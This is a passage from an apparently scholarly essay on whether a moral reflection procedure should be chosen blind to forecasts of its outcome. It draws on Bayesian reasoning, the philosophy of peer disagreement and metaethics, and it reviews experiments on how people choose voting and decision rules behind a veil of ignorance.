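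Sometimes the hidden fact matters a great deal. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) discuss algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so an algorithm that ignores gender overestimates the danger women pose. Including gender would allow courts to detain fewer people, particularly women, without making the public less safe. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that designers must show that a blinded algorithm is fair rather than assume it.

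Uchida's blind reviewers could still read a two-page account of the research, so the small loss at the conference is weak evidence that hiding a forecast of the outcome would cause little loss.

Vermeule's own explanation of the Constitution is that the Framers thought self-interest was better than impartial reason at getting people to act. Officials who can't tell how they will benefit can therefore be expected to start fewer projects. Congress is subject to several veil rules and the president to hardly any, which makes sense if the Framers feared an overactive legislature and a feeble executive. They accepted some self-interested decisions from the president in order to get decisions at all.

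This effect could be good or bad for a reflection procedure, depending on the risk of catastrophe, *p*. In the invented example, a blind choice is worth 7 − 107*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below about 6.5%. If doing nothing is worth 0, apathy that stalls the project is harmful when the risk is below that level and protects people when it is above.

But Vermeule is interpreting a constitution and doesn't measure anyone's motivation. People may also work hard behind a veil if they are confident about what it hides. Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers would keep building because they imagine the result will vindicate Islam. A veil would probably discourage people who doubt themselves more than it would discourage fanatics, which is the opposite of what anyone would want.

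Blindness can also motivate the people being evaluated. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) models an evaluator who decides in advance whether to hold blind auditions. If her bias is above a certain threshold, she prefers them, because they encourage the most able performers to make an effort. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) studies an evaluator who can't commit to a fixed standard. When she knows each applicant's ability, her standard varies too steeply with it. By analogy, people might design reflection procedures more carefully if they couldn't win support by promising a popular conclusion.

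### When ignorance is useful

In the example, the only benefit counted for blind choice is that it prevents partiality, but ignorance can have other benefits. The legal scholar Fitts (1990) describes four of them in *Can Ignorance Be Bliss?*

1. It can make decisions more rational. Voters who rely on party labels ignore most political detail, and may choose better than they would if they tried to absorb it all.
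2. It can stop people from hurting one another in pursuit of their own advantage. If police offer each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for informing on the other, both would be better off if the offer never reached them.
3. It can prevent deadlock. Politicians who leave a divisive question unexamined may find it easier to agree about everything else.
4. It can act as a veil of ignorance.

The second and third benefits matter most for a reflection procedure that rival groups have to accept. Fitts gives examples from American history. During the Civil War, Congress couldn't agree to raise property taxes, because everyone could see who would pay. It did agree on an income tax, which was so new that nobody knew which constituencies would bear the cost. In 1985, Congress passed a budget law that set its targets years ahead, so members couldn't easily predict whose programmes would suffer.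 Wars and deficits also put pressure on legislators, so these cases are better evidence that ignorance can accompany agreement than that it causes it.

A veil that hides too little may be worse than none. Fitts points out that making a rule permanent helps people agree only if they can't tell who will benefit. Campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate know what a constitutional amendment would do, and its permanence makes them fight harder. The outcome of a reflection procedure could last far longer than any amendment. If activists can guess which side a procedure favours, telling them that the result is final will make them try harder to control which procedure is chosen.

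The veil may also cover some people and not others. When Congress passes a vague law and leaves the details to an agency, the public can't see what burdens the law will impose, but lobbyists and congressional committees can follow the agency's work and influence it. The expected values in the invented example don't capture this danger. If a supposedly blind chooser secretly read the forecast, the expected value would rise from 1.65 to 5.38, because she would avoid most catastrophes while favouring herself. But she would have cheated the people who agreed to choose blind on the understanding that nobody would look, and they would have less reason to keep the rest of the agreement.

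Fitts's main example is the competition between America's two parties. For much of the century before 1968, either party could hope to win both Congress and the presidency, so neither gained much by strengthening one branch at the other's expense. After 1968, Republicans usually held the White House and Democrats Congress. Each party then had a reason to defend the branch it held, and Fitts thinks this partly explains why they fought more over vetoes, executive secrecy and appointments. But both branches have changed hands repeatedly since he wrote in 1990, and the fights have continued. Uncertainty about who will hold power later may do little to restrain people who care mainly about winning now.

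Fitts expects open discussion to improve most decisions and doesn't think less information is generally better. Like Vermeule, he leaves the size of the drawbacks and benefits to be settled case by case. For a reflection procedure, supporters of full view and supporters of blind choice disagree first about the risk that a design which looks sound will end in catastrophe. Supporters of full view think the risk is high enough to justify looking at the outcome. Supporters of blind choice can reply that it is small, or that many outcomes which look catastrophic today would be improvements. The two sides also disagree about how much the public loses when choosers get their way, how much of that loss blindness prevents, and how likely a forecast is to start a fight. A catastrophe screen depends most on its combined rate of misses and false alarms, and on whether the people running it would recognise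 a catastrophe that benefited them.

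## Whether an outcome is evidence about the procedure that produced it

The worked comparison gave every outcome a known value, so a chooser who foresaw a catastrophe could be sure it was one. A real chooser would know only that a procedure ends up endorsing something she finds appalling. Either the procedure is defective or she is mistaken about morality, and she has to judge how likely each explanation is.

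### One number in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose the chooser has studied a procedure's design and thinks it 80% likely to be sound. A forecast then tells her that it ends by endorsing an atrocity. She thinks a sound procedure would do this 1% of the time and a defective one 20% of the time. Her confidence that the procedure is sound should fall to

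(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20) ≈ 17%.

The verdict is strong evidence against the procedure because a defective procedure is twenty times as likely to produce it as a sound one is. She could still think the procedure probably sound only if she had started out more than 95% confident in its design.

A surprising verdict should usually lower confidence in the procedure only slightly. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a reflection procedure is sound, then learns of a forecast that it will lead people to give legal rights to rivers. If she would expect this outcome from 30% of sound procedures and 40% of defective ones, her confidence should fall only to 75%. People use a reflection procedure because they expect some of their opinions to change, so a sound one should sometimes surprise them.

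Suppose a colleague sees the forecast about rivers and hates it. He can't believe that a sound procedure would often end there, so he puts the probability at 1% where she put it at 30%. His confidence falls to 9%, which is lower than hers after the atrocity. He has used the formula correctly and may be entirely sincere. His partiality affected only the 1% estimate, so checking his arithmetic would not reveal it.

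Other people can make this harder for him by asking for his probabilities before anyone sees the forecast. His probabilities for the verdicts a sound procedure might reach must add up to 100%, so if he gives tiny probabilities to the ones he would dislike, he must give nearly everything to the ones he would like. His colleagues can then ask why he expects reflection to change so little. He must also let good news raise his confidence in the procedure. In the first example, learning that the procedure does *not* endorse the atrocity should raise the chooser's confidence from 80% to 83%. His confidence would fall much further if the procedure did endorse it, but that is unlikely enough that the expected change is zero. If someone's trust would fall whatever the forecast contained, he is not learning anything from it.

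The atrocity might come with a justification that she can't fault. This should reassure her only if defective procedures seldom produce such justifications. If a sound procedure always produced one and a defective procedure did so half the time, her confidence in the procedure would recover from 17% to 29%. If the justification came from an AI that could argue equally well for anything, her confidence would stay at 17%.

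### Dividing the blame

The colleague's 1% depends mostly on how sure he is that the verdict is false. A slightly fuller model makes this explicit. Suppose a procedure has to answer a yes-or-no moral question. A sound procedure gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a defective one does no better than a coin. The chooser is 80% confident that the procedure is sound, and the forecast is that it will answer yes. If *q* is the probability she first gave to yes being right, then a sound procedure would answer yes with probability

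0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*),

and a defective one with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule then revises her opinion of the procedure and her opinion of the answer together.

| Initial confidence that the answer is right | Confidence in the answer after the forecast | Confidence that the procedure is sound after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% | 59% |
| 1% | 4% | 46% |

Someone with no opinion on the question learns nothing about the procedure from its answer, but becomes more confident that the answer is right. Someone who thought the answer was very probably wrong should trust the procedure less, but also consider the answer more likely to be right than before. It would be a mistake in every row to put all the blame on the procedure.

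The same method can go badly wrong over a series of verdicts. Suppose a man is 90% confident in each of five moral opinions, all of them false, and a sound procedure contradicts every one. If he treats the five questions as unrelated, his confidence that the procedure is sound falls from 80% to about 2%. A woman who held the opposite, true opinions with the same confidence would end up 98% confident that it is sound. Both have reasoned properly from their own starting points, but the man now distrusts the procedure that was his best chance of discovering his errors.

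He would do much better if he suspected that his opinions had a common source, such as the prejudices he grew up with, so that they were either all correct or all wrong. The five contradictions would then raise his trust in the procedure to 88% and leave him 89% sure that he was mistaken. A defective procedure that answers at random would contradict all five of his opinions only one time in 32, while a sound one would do so fairly often if his whole outlook was wrong. But defective procedures may have prejudices too. If a defective one had a 50% chance of contradicting him on all five, his trust would fall to 32%.

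*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) gives a simpler example of how this kind of scoring misleads. Two friends judge a long series of horse races, and each begins by thinking the other just as good a judge. They never learn who won. Suppose one of them, whenever they disagree, is 70% confident that he is right. After enough races, he will be almost certain that he is the better judge, though his only evidence is that his friend keeps disagreeing with him. Elga calls this absurd, and concludes that you should give the verdict of someone you regard as an equal the same weight as your own.

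The man with five opinions is in a somewhat different position, because from the start he trusted his opinions slightly more than he trusted the procedure. But he too is judging the procedure's answers by comparing them with his own, and he has no other evidence that they are bad.

### Setting one's own answer aside

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* states a principle, Independence, that forbids this. When I decide how far someone's opinion on a question should change mine, I must judge how reliable they are without relying on the reasoning behind my own answer. The principle is meant to stop people from dismissing disagreement on the grounds that they are right, so anyone who disagrees must be wrong. A non-expert could use that argument to dismiss every expert in a field.

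In his standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend should become much less confident in her answer, and she can't restore her confidence by pointing out that $43 is the right answer. The colleague who hated the verdict on rivers makes the same mistake if his only reason for writing 1% is that rivers obviously don't have rights.

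Critics reply that the principle must sometimes fail. In a case Elga discusses, two people divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The two answers are clearly not equally likely, yet the only thing wrong with $280 seems to be that it's a ridiculous answer. Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey press the objection with cases where someone is justified in being certain. In Christensen's version, a diner works out her share on paper, checks it, repeats it several times on a calculator, and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, gets $45. The diner will reasonably suspect that something is wrong with her friend, and according to Sosa, her only reason to think so is the disagreement itself.

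Both cases have a similar solution. Elga asks what the diner would have said, before doing the sum, about a disagreement in which she found her friend's answer insane. Most people would say the friend was probably wrong, and they can say so without knowing either answer. Christensen's careful diner can also reason without mentioning $43, and she could have written down her argument before the bill arrived. Two people who checked so thoroughly would almost never sincerely announce different answers, so if their answers differ, one of them is probably confused, drunk or joking. She knows that she isn't joking and has no sign of being drunk, but she can't be as sure about her friend.

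A chooser can prepare for a forecast in the same way. Before seeing it, she might write that a procedure is probably defective if it ends in something almost everybody finds monstrous. That rule doesn't depend on which side of a dispute wins, so she can apply it without relying on her own answer to the disputed question. Independence therefore permits the catastrophe screen's broad warning, but it doesn't let her object to a procedure because of which side won.

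The comparison with arithmetic is limited. The diner checked her answer with a calculator, but we have no similar way to check moral answers. Christensen adds that people hardly ever disagree about matters as certain as 2 + 2 = 4, so we can infer little about controversial questions from the freedom to stand firm there. Elga also complicates his own case. Suppose the friend finds $28 just as insane as the diner finds $280, and in past disputes of this kind each has had to back down about half the time. The diner should then think they are equally likely to be right. Similarly, people at the end of a long reflection might be as horrified by our farms and prisons as we are by their world. How much our horror should count against a procedure then depends on how often such horror has been justified, and earlier generations were often horrified by the wrong things.

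Independence can also seem unfair to people who were already right. Suppose an abolitionist in 1800 learns that a procedure she trusted would endorse slavery. It seems wrong that she should have to lose any confidence in a belief that is true and well supported. The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises this objection with two people called Right and Wrong, who respect each other's judgement equally. Their shared evidence supports giving a claim a probability of 0.2. Right gives it 0.2 and Wrong gives it 0.8, so if they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that Right should be rationally required to revise the probability as much as Wrong.

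Christensen answers that it doesn't. Wrong has two reasons to move to 0.2, the original evidence and Right's opinion, so stopping at 0.5 is still a mistake. Right responded well to the original evidence and then met further evidence that was misleading, and taking misleading evidence seriously is not a defect. This answer is convincing as an account of what it is reasonable to believe, but less so as a guide to action. The abolitionist might accept that the forecast should lower her confidence that slavery is wrong from 99% to, say, 90%, and still refuse to help build a machine with a 90% chance of doing a terrible thing.

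People can apply Independence to part of their thinking without abandoning the rest. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a doctor called Freny whose patient's blood test results rule out two diseases, the first by very simple reasoning and the second only by complicated statistics. Freny then learns that someone has given her a drug that impairs complicated statistical reasoning but not simple reasoning. She should stay confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease but become unsure about the second. A chooser might likewise distrust her views on population growth or the distant future, where she has to balance many considerations, but keep trusting her view that it is wrong to torture people for fun.

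She can also correct for a bias she knows about. In another of Christensen's examples, Alicia is 99% sure of a conclusion about some birthdays when she learns she has taken a drug that makes such conclusions wrong 30% of the time. She should treat herself as a measuring instrument with a known fault and lower her confidence to about 70%. If the colleague who wrote 1% knew that sound procedures reach 20% of the verdicts he rates at 1%, he should replace his 1% with 20%. His confidence in the procedure would then be 67% instead of 9%. Nobody has a record of how often long moral reflection reaches the verdicts people consider unlikely, but researchers could start one on a small scale by asking people to predict where shorter deliberations will end.

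### When the disagreement covers most of morality

The more two parties disagree about, the more they have to set aside to judge each other fairly. Elga describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it, because she thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Elga argues that if Ann set those views aside too, she would have no definite opinion about how likely Beth is to be right. She might still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they could also disagree about whether good mathematicians make good moral judges.

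Vavova (2014) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that a disagreement with a friend who shares most of your moral views should trouble you, because the shared views give you grounds for trusting her. A disagreement with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question, should hardly trouble you. Vavova holds that you must change your mind only if you have independent reason to think the other person is at least as good a judge as you. She rejects a rule that is easy to confuse with this one, that you must change your mind unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge. That rule would let someone who disagreed with you about everything force you to give up all your beliefs.

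A chooser has some reason to change her mind even if the procedure she picked contradicts nearly every moral belief she has. Vavova's argument seems to let her dismiss any outcome that alien, because the procedure then looks like Clarisse. But Clarisse is a stranger with nothing to recommend her, while the chooser picked the procedure for its design, thinking that the participants would have good information, hear every side and have plenty of time. She had these grounds for trust before she knew any verdict, so they count even under Vavova's preferred rule.

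How much reason she has to suspect the procedure depends on whether her standards for a good design survive its verdict. She may have trusted the procedure because it gives everyone an equal say, and then learned that it would conclude that people are not equal. If that verdict is right, one of her reasons for trusting the procedure was wrong. The verdict therefore undermines itself in a way that a verdict about rivers doesn't, and it gives her a reason for suspicion based on the procedure's design.

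A defender of blind choice might go further and say that our moral opinions come from a procedure nobody designed to find the truth, so perhaps we should not use any of them to judge another procedure. The best-known argument of this kind appeals to evolution. Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Sharon Street compares learning that evolution shaped our values to learning that a hypnotist gave us our beliefs about American presidents. Those beliefs might be true, but we would have no reason to expect them to be.

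Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, thinks this argument sets too high a standard if it requires us to defend our moral beliefs without relying on any of them. No other faculty could meet that standard. We can check one sense against another, but if we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we have nothing left to check them with. We would even have to give up the theory of evolution, because the evidence for it comes from observation.

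Vavova develops the point into a dilemma in a later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. If we may use some of our moral beliefs to look for errors in the others, we can correct ourselves. We might keep the belief that pain is bad and use it to expose a prejudice that lets us ignore some people's pain. If we may not, we can't learn that we are mistaken. For example, to show that evolution has misled us about morality, someone has to assume that what is right differs from what helps us reproduce, and that is already a view about what morality is like.

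Her critics reply that some evidence of error needs no moral assumptions. If you learned that a drug had impaired your reasoning about right and wrong altogether, you would have cause for doubt whatever you thought about morality. That is fair, but a forecast of a procedure's outcome isn't evidence of that kind. The chooser learns from it that the procedure's conclusions differ from her own, and she needs some moral beliefs to judge which are more likely to be wrong.

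The dilemma also weakens the claim that blind choice is neutral. Someone choosing blind still has to decide that a procedure should consult everyone, forbid threats and allow time for second thoughts, and she takes these standards from present moral opinion. If present opinion is too corrupt to be trusted about outcomes, it is unclear why it should be trusted about procedures. The best answer is probably that people agree more about fair procedures than about particular conclusions, and have less to gain from bending them. But if judgements about procedures are only more reliable in general, the most secure judgements about outcomes can count as evidence too.

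### Why not believe the verdict now?

A forecast also raises a puzzle for anyone who trusts a procedure completely, because seeing the outcome appears to make the procedure either unnecessary or untrustworthy. Suppose someone is sure that a century of reflection would get the ethics of eating animals right, and she learns from a perfect forecast that it will end by condemning the practice. She ought to condemn it today, but then she has nothing more to learn on that question from the century of reflection. If she can't believe the verdict, she doesn't trust the procedure as much as she said.

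Elga gives a precise account of this sort of trust. I treat a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning that she gives rain a probability of 60%, I give it 60% too. In symbols, where *H* is any claim about the weather and *P′* stands for the forecaster's probabilities,

*P*(*H* | the forecaster has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*).

Under the Reflection Principle, a much-debated rule in the theory of rational belief, people should treat their future selves as experts in this way. If I know that tomorrow I will think rain is 25% likely, I should already think so today.

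The puzzle is less severe in practice because complete trust is rarely reasonable. Elga would believe a forecaster who predicted snow, but would conclude that she was crazy if she predicted that it would rain eggplants. Someone who is 80% confident in a procedure should move only part of the way towards its verdict, as in the table above. They can then believe that the verdict is probably right and still want the reflection carried out, just as a patient who believes a diagnosis may still want the biopsy.

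Future selves can also be worse judges than present ones, because they may be impaired or have forgotten something. A man who expects to be drunk at midnight shouldn't adopt the confidence he will then have in his driving. In Elga's example, Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. He shouldn't doubt it now. He should believe what his future self would believe if he got back the information he had lost. The same test applies to the father who learned that ten years of study would leave him caring no more about his daughter than about a stranger. If he would no longer think that was right once he vividly remembered what it was like to love her, he has lost something through the study, and its conclusion deserves less weight.

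A very long reflection creates a further difficulty. Elga thinks people should usually trust their future selves a good deal across ordinary changes of mind, because the two selves agree about most things. After a religious conversion or an intellectual revolution, they may share so little that each regards the other as unreliable. A hundred years of reflection could produce a change that large even if each year's change was modest. Someone might trust next year's self, and expect that self to trust the following year's, without trusting the self at the end of the series. If a forecast shows her only the end, that end will look worse to her than any of the steps would. Seeing a few intermediate stages would help her tell gradual learning from a sudden break.

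Someone who accepts a predicted verdict early also gets it without the reasons. She may know that people will condemn eating meat, but not whether this is because animals suffer, because they have rights, or because of something nobody has thought of yet. She therefore can't tell whether eating oysters is wrong too. She also can't expect other people to obey a prediction. A minister who declared an assembly unnecessary because she already knew what it would recommend would lose most of the legitimacy that made holding one attractive.

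Suppose a chooser who is blind to outcomes is 80% confident in each of two procedures. She then learns that one would answer yes to a moral question and the other no. With the accuracy figures used in the table, and no opinion of her own about the question, her confidence in each should fall to 66%. If she learned instead that they agreed, it should rise to 86%. She doesn't need to know what either procedure said, so an official could tell her only whether they agree. This partial blinding would give her evidence about their quality that she couldn't use to favour her own side. The figures assume that the two procedures fail independently, and agreement would be much weaker evidence if the same people had built the same mistakes into both.

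Someone who chooses a procedure blind avoids this puzzle, because she can't be asked to believe a verdict she doesn't know. But she may be promising to carry out a verdict she would reject if she knew it. If she makes that promise to keep the peace, she is relying on the fairness of the bargain rather than on the procedure's ability to find the right answer.

### If reflection makes the answer right

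So far, a "sound" procedure has meant one that tends to find moral truths that exist independently of it. Many philosophers think there are no such truths. On their view, as on Yudkowsky's, ideal reflection determines what is valuable for a person rather than discovering it. A terrible verdict then can't be evidence that the procedure missed the truth, because there is no separate truth to miss.

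The philosopher David Enoch argues that people who think the right moral answer is whatever a reflection procedure produces have no reason to improve the procedure. People clean a watch and replace its battery because they want it to match the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dirty watch would be as good as a clean one. Enoch concludes that anyone who insists on informed and careful reflection is either assuming an independent truth after all or adjusting the theory until it produces answers they already like. Arthur Ripstein similarly argues that nobody can choose among the many possible ways to idealise a person without looking at the results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard.

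Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers by describing a test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The organisers make sure she is equally hungry for each flavour, has a clean palate, and doesn't taste the first one just after brushing her teeth. They can run the test double-blind, so that even its designer doesn't know which flavour is winning. There is no fact about which flavour she *ought* to like, but there are facts about what each one tastes like, and a good test lets her taste them properly. Sobel says the same holds for larger choices, where people should be well informed because otherwise they want something as they falsely imagine it rather than as it is.

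An outcome can be evidence of error even if reflection determines what is right, because a procedure goes wrong when the people in it misunderstand what they are choosing. Suppose a forecast shows an assembly endorsing long solitary confinement for petty thieves. The forecast gives the organisers a reason to check whether the members know what a year alone in a cell does to someone, though it doesn't prove that they made a mistake. If the members change their minds after talking to former prisoners, their first verdict was an error by their own standards.

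Bayes' rule still applies on this view, but the probabilities mean something different. The chooser estimates how likely it is that well-informed people would endorse an atrocity, rather than how likely it is that the atrocity is morally right. This is a question about psychology, so her dislike of a verdict has no direct bearing on the answer, and research could in principle prove her wrong. She may still be partial, guessing that other people would agree with her if they understood, but her partiality is easier to detect.

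Sobel's example also shows that someone can design a reflection procedure well without seeing its results, contrary to what Ripstein claims. This gives blind choice only limited support, because Sobel is defending a theory of what is good for one person, and he admits that taste is much easier to treat this way than morality. The taster's choice of flavor doesn't harm anyone else. But when a group reflects on how to treat outsiders, knowing what will happen to them may not change what the group wants.

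The "selfish bastards", Yudkowsky's 90% of humanity, are in that position, since full information wouldn't stop them from wanting to hurt artificial people. If ideal reflection settles what is right for each person, they haven't made an error, and a forecast of their world is no evidence that the procedure worked badly. The other 10% would have to say that they want something different and refuse to help. The artificial people would also have their own values, so hurting them wouldn't be right for them just because the 90% concluded it was right for themselves.

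## How much partiality blindness removes

Choosing blind gives up whatever a forecast of the outcome could reveal about a procedure's defects, so it is worthwhile only if it makes choosers much less partial. Psychologists and economists don't seem to have tested whether it does when people choose a procedure for moral reflection. But they have studied people choosing voting rules, hiring criteria and principles of fairness, both with and without knowing how the choice would affect them.

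### Choosing a rule before learning one's stake

In *Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2021), 150 people, most of them students in Mannheim, decided in groups of three whether to carry out a project. In one version, each member was equally likely to lose €3, lose €1, gain €1 or gain €3 if the project went ahead, and nobody gained or lost anything if it didn't. Before each decision, each member chose between two rules for making it, and a computer applied the rule that one randomly selected member had chosen. The rules included a majority vote, a coin toss and abandoning the project.

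In the first twelve rounds, people picked a rule before learning whether they would gain or lose. In the last six, they learned this first. Hoffmann and Renes (2016) give the percentages for this version in an earlier paper. When the choice was between a vote and abandoning the project, 88% of people who didn't know their stake picked the vote. Among those who knew, 95% of the gainers picked the vote and all the losers picked abandonment. When the choice was between a coin toss and abandonment, people who didn't know their stake split almost evenly. Among those who knew, 95% of the gainers picked the coin toss and all the losers picked abandonment.

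Each of the later percentages comes from only about twenty people, but the pattern was similar with different stakes. People mostly followed their own expected earnings throughout. Ignorance worked without making them more generous because, while they didn't know their stake, the rule with the highest expected earnings for each of them was also the best one for the group. Buchanan and Tullock expected the same of people choosing a constitution.

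The harm this partiality does depends on who can act on it, and ignorance is especially valuable when everyone has to consent. If everyone votes in their own interest, a majority vote in this version earns the group €1.50 on average. If one randomly chosen member can cancel the vote after learning her stake, and does so whenever she would lose, the average falls only to €1.25, because three-quarters of the votes she cancels would have failed anyway. If *any* member can cancel it, the vote takes place only when all three would gain, which happens one time in eight, and the average falls to €0.75.

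Partiality also did little harm when the only alternative to a good rule was a coin toss. The experiment's most efficient rule, in theory, is for members to report what the project is worth to them and compensate one another. In the same version, 81% preferred this rule to the coin before they knew their stake, and 87% did afterwards. Both gainers and losers would rather have some influence than none. Someone with a vague forecast of several reflection procedures is in a similar position, because she can't be sure that any of them will give her the result she wants, though an exact forecast might show her one that will.

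People who don't know their stake can still choose a bad rule. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experiment by Dirk Engelmann and colleagues, participants chose a voting rule before they knew what they stood to gain or lose. A simple majority would approve a project that gives two members €1 each and takes €7 from a third, even though the group loses €5 overall, so a group that expects such cases needs a stricter rule. The participants paid some attention to minorities with a lot at stake, but they still chose inefficient rules. According to Hoffmann and Renes, these choices cost participants more than a third of the expected gains on average.

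### Knowing what one wants but not which rule delivers it

In Mannheim, people didn't know at first what they wanted from the project, whereas someone choosing a reflection procedure blind still has her convictions. Harms, Landwehr and colleagues (2020) came closer to that situation in *Deciding how to decide on public goods provision*. They also put 162 people in groups of three, but everyone knew from the start what the project was worth to them. Each person chose between a majority vote and a computerised "expert" that would approve the project only if the group's total gains exceeded its losses.

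Some people received no further information. Some learned whether most of the group would gain, so they could tell how a vote would probably go. Others learned whether the group as a whole would gain, so they could tell what the expert would decide.

| What people knew besides their own stake | Estimated share choosing the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| Most of the group shared their interest | 75% |
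| Most of the group had the opposite interest | 36–43% |
| The expert would decide in their favour | 24–43% |
| The expert would decide against them | 66–72% |

Learning which side the majority was on changed people's support for a vote by 32 points if they would lose from the project and by 39 points if they would gain. Support fell by at least 21 points when they learned that the majority was on the other side. It rose by only 11 points when they learned that the majority was on their side, and that rise may have been due to chance.

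More than a third of people still chose a vote they could expect to lose. Harms and colleagues suggest that these people valued voting for its own sake, though some may have misunderstood the game. Loyalty to a principle also cost them only a small sum of money at most, and people might be less loyal to a procedure that was going to end their religion.

### When moral opinions are at stake

Surveys about real political questions resemble the situation of a chooser who favours her own moral opinions more closely than laboratory games do. Werner (2019), in *If I'll win it, I want it*, asked 1,289 Dutch people about ten proposals, such as allowing abortion after the third month, admitting more migrants and raising taxes on high incomes. For each proposal, they said whether they supported it, whether they thought most people agreed with them, and whether there should be a binding national or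 municipal referendum on it.

Most people had no settled view of referendums, since 832 of them, or 65%, wanted referendums on some of the ten proposals and opposed them on others. The same person was more likely to want a referendum on a change they supported, and also when they thought most people shared their opinion. Adding these two considerations to Werner's statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 17% to 25%, which still left most of the variation unexplained. Immigration was an exception, because people who wanted more migrants were less keen on a referendum about it, perhaps because they expected to lose.

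Werner compared answers given by the same person, so differences in education or trust between people can't explain the pattern. But people who want a referendum may also persuade themselves that they would win it. *Cue-taking, populist attitudes, and support for holding a referendum* reports survey experiments in Austria and Germany in which support for a referendum depended mainly on people's own view of the policy and their preferred party's position, and much less on the opinions of experts and the general public. People seem to want a referendum on a policy they like without calculating very carefully whether they would win.

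People judge voting systems in a similar way. During the 2012 French presidential election, Blais, Laslier and colleagues invited people online to vote for the real candidates under four systems and then name their favourite system (*Citizens’ preferences about voting rules*). Voters preferred systems that helped their candidate.

None of these studies hid the outcome from a comparison group, so they show partiality but not how much blindness would reduce it. *Choosing an Electoral Rule* (Bol, Blais and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on this. In its experiment, 252 people in Britain and France held elections in groups of 21. Each person had a position on a scale from 0 to 20 and earned more points when the winning candidate was close to it. The groups tried both plurality, where each person votes for one candidate, and approval voting, where each person can vote for as many as they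 like. Everyone saw which candidates had won under each system. The researchers then reshuffled the positions and asked people which system they wanted next, once before telling them their new position and once after.

Participants earned about 15 points on average over four elections under either system, but approval voting usually spread the points among more people. It therefore suited participants with egalitarian views, which Bol and colleagues measured with two survey questions. The predicted chance of choosing approval voting was 15 percentage points higher for the most egalitarian participant than for the least when people knew their position, and 30 percentage points higher when they didn't. Self-interest made a difference of about 30 percentage points when people knew their position, and much less when they didn't.

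The experiment was too small to settle these comparisons. The two effects of egalitarian views might really be equal, and the effect of self-interest might be chance. But there is no sign that hiding people's positions made their moral opinions matter less. The veil took away their reason to favour themselves, so they could vote according to their values.

In sessions where the two systems had spread the points about equally, egalitarians and others chose alike. People apparently needed to see a difference in results before they knew which system their values favoured. This gives some support to blind choice, which hides the results, but there were only twelve sessions and the organisers did not decide which ones would have similar results.

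A chooser who is blind to outcomes may still be able to guess them. Someone who wants religion to survive might guess that ten years of reading philosophy would weaken people's faith more than ten years of living in a village. In the earlier numerical example, a blind chooser who correctly guessed three times out of four which safe procedure was tilted towards her side would do half as much harm as one who could see the outcomes. To prevent this, organisers would have to limit the choice to procedures whose results are hard to predict, or let people with opposing convictions choose together.

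### Fixing the standard first

Partial people may change their idea of what a good option is, rather than simply choosing the option they like and defending it with a bad argument. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) describes three studies in which participants considered men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. Participants decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex had, though they did not think the men and women had different strengths. If the man was well educated, for example, they thought education more important for a police chief.

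When participants committed themselves to criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. A minister who reads the forecasts for her two assemblies could reason as participants did without that commitment. If the three-day assembly would agree with her, she might decide that a good assembly is brief and keeps its members' impressions fresh. If the six-month assembly would, she might decide that members need time to master the subject. Either argument would sound reasonable, and she might believe it. If she had to commit to a length before seeing the forecasts, she couldn't adjust it to suit herself.

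Committing to criteria early helps less if people know which ones will favour their side. An employer who wants to hire men can demand great physical strength before seeing any applications. A religious minister might require every reflection procedure to weigh tradition heavily, and an atheist might require long training in science. So a rule that makes people set their criteria early should also make them explain why each one matters, and let their opponents question it.

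People can also become partial while learning the facts. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had 94 pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same evidence. Before reading it, half of the pairs learned who would represent each side. The other half learned this after reading the evidence but before negotiating.

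Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 72% reached a settlement, compared with 94% of those who read the evidence first. The pairs who learned their roles first also disagreed more about what a judge would award. Their motorcyclist's side expected about $18,500 more than the driver's side, while the gap was about $7,000 among pairs who read the evidence first. Pairs who read the evidence first had the same selfish reasons to bargain hard, but they had formed an opinion of the case before they knew which side they were on.

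Temporary blindness was enough to produce most of this benefit. People choosing a reflection procedure might similarly study the designs and agree on their merits before looking at the forecasts. They would probably be less partial than if they had started with the forecasts, and they could still stop a catastrophe. But the negotiators arrived with no opinion about the motorcyclist, whereas most people have had moral convictions since childhood, so an organiser can't arrange for them to read the evidence before they form a view.

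### What people choose behind a veil

The experiments so far withheld real information from people. Others asked people to imagine not knowing who they are, as Rawls and Harsanyi proposed. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven such experiments with 6,261 participants. In one dilemma, a hospital can take oxygen away from one patient to save nine others. Participants first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the ten, and then said what the hospital should do.

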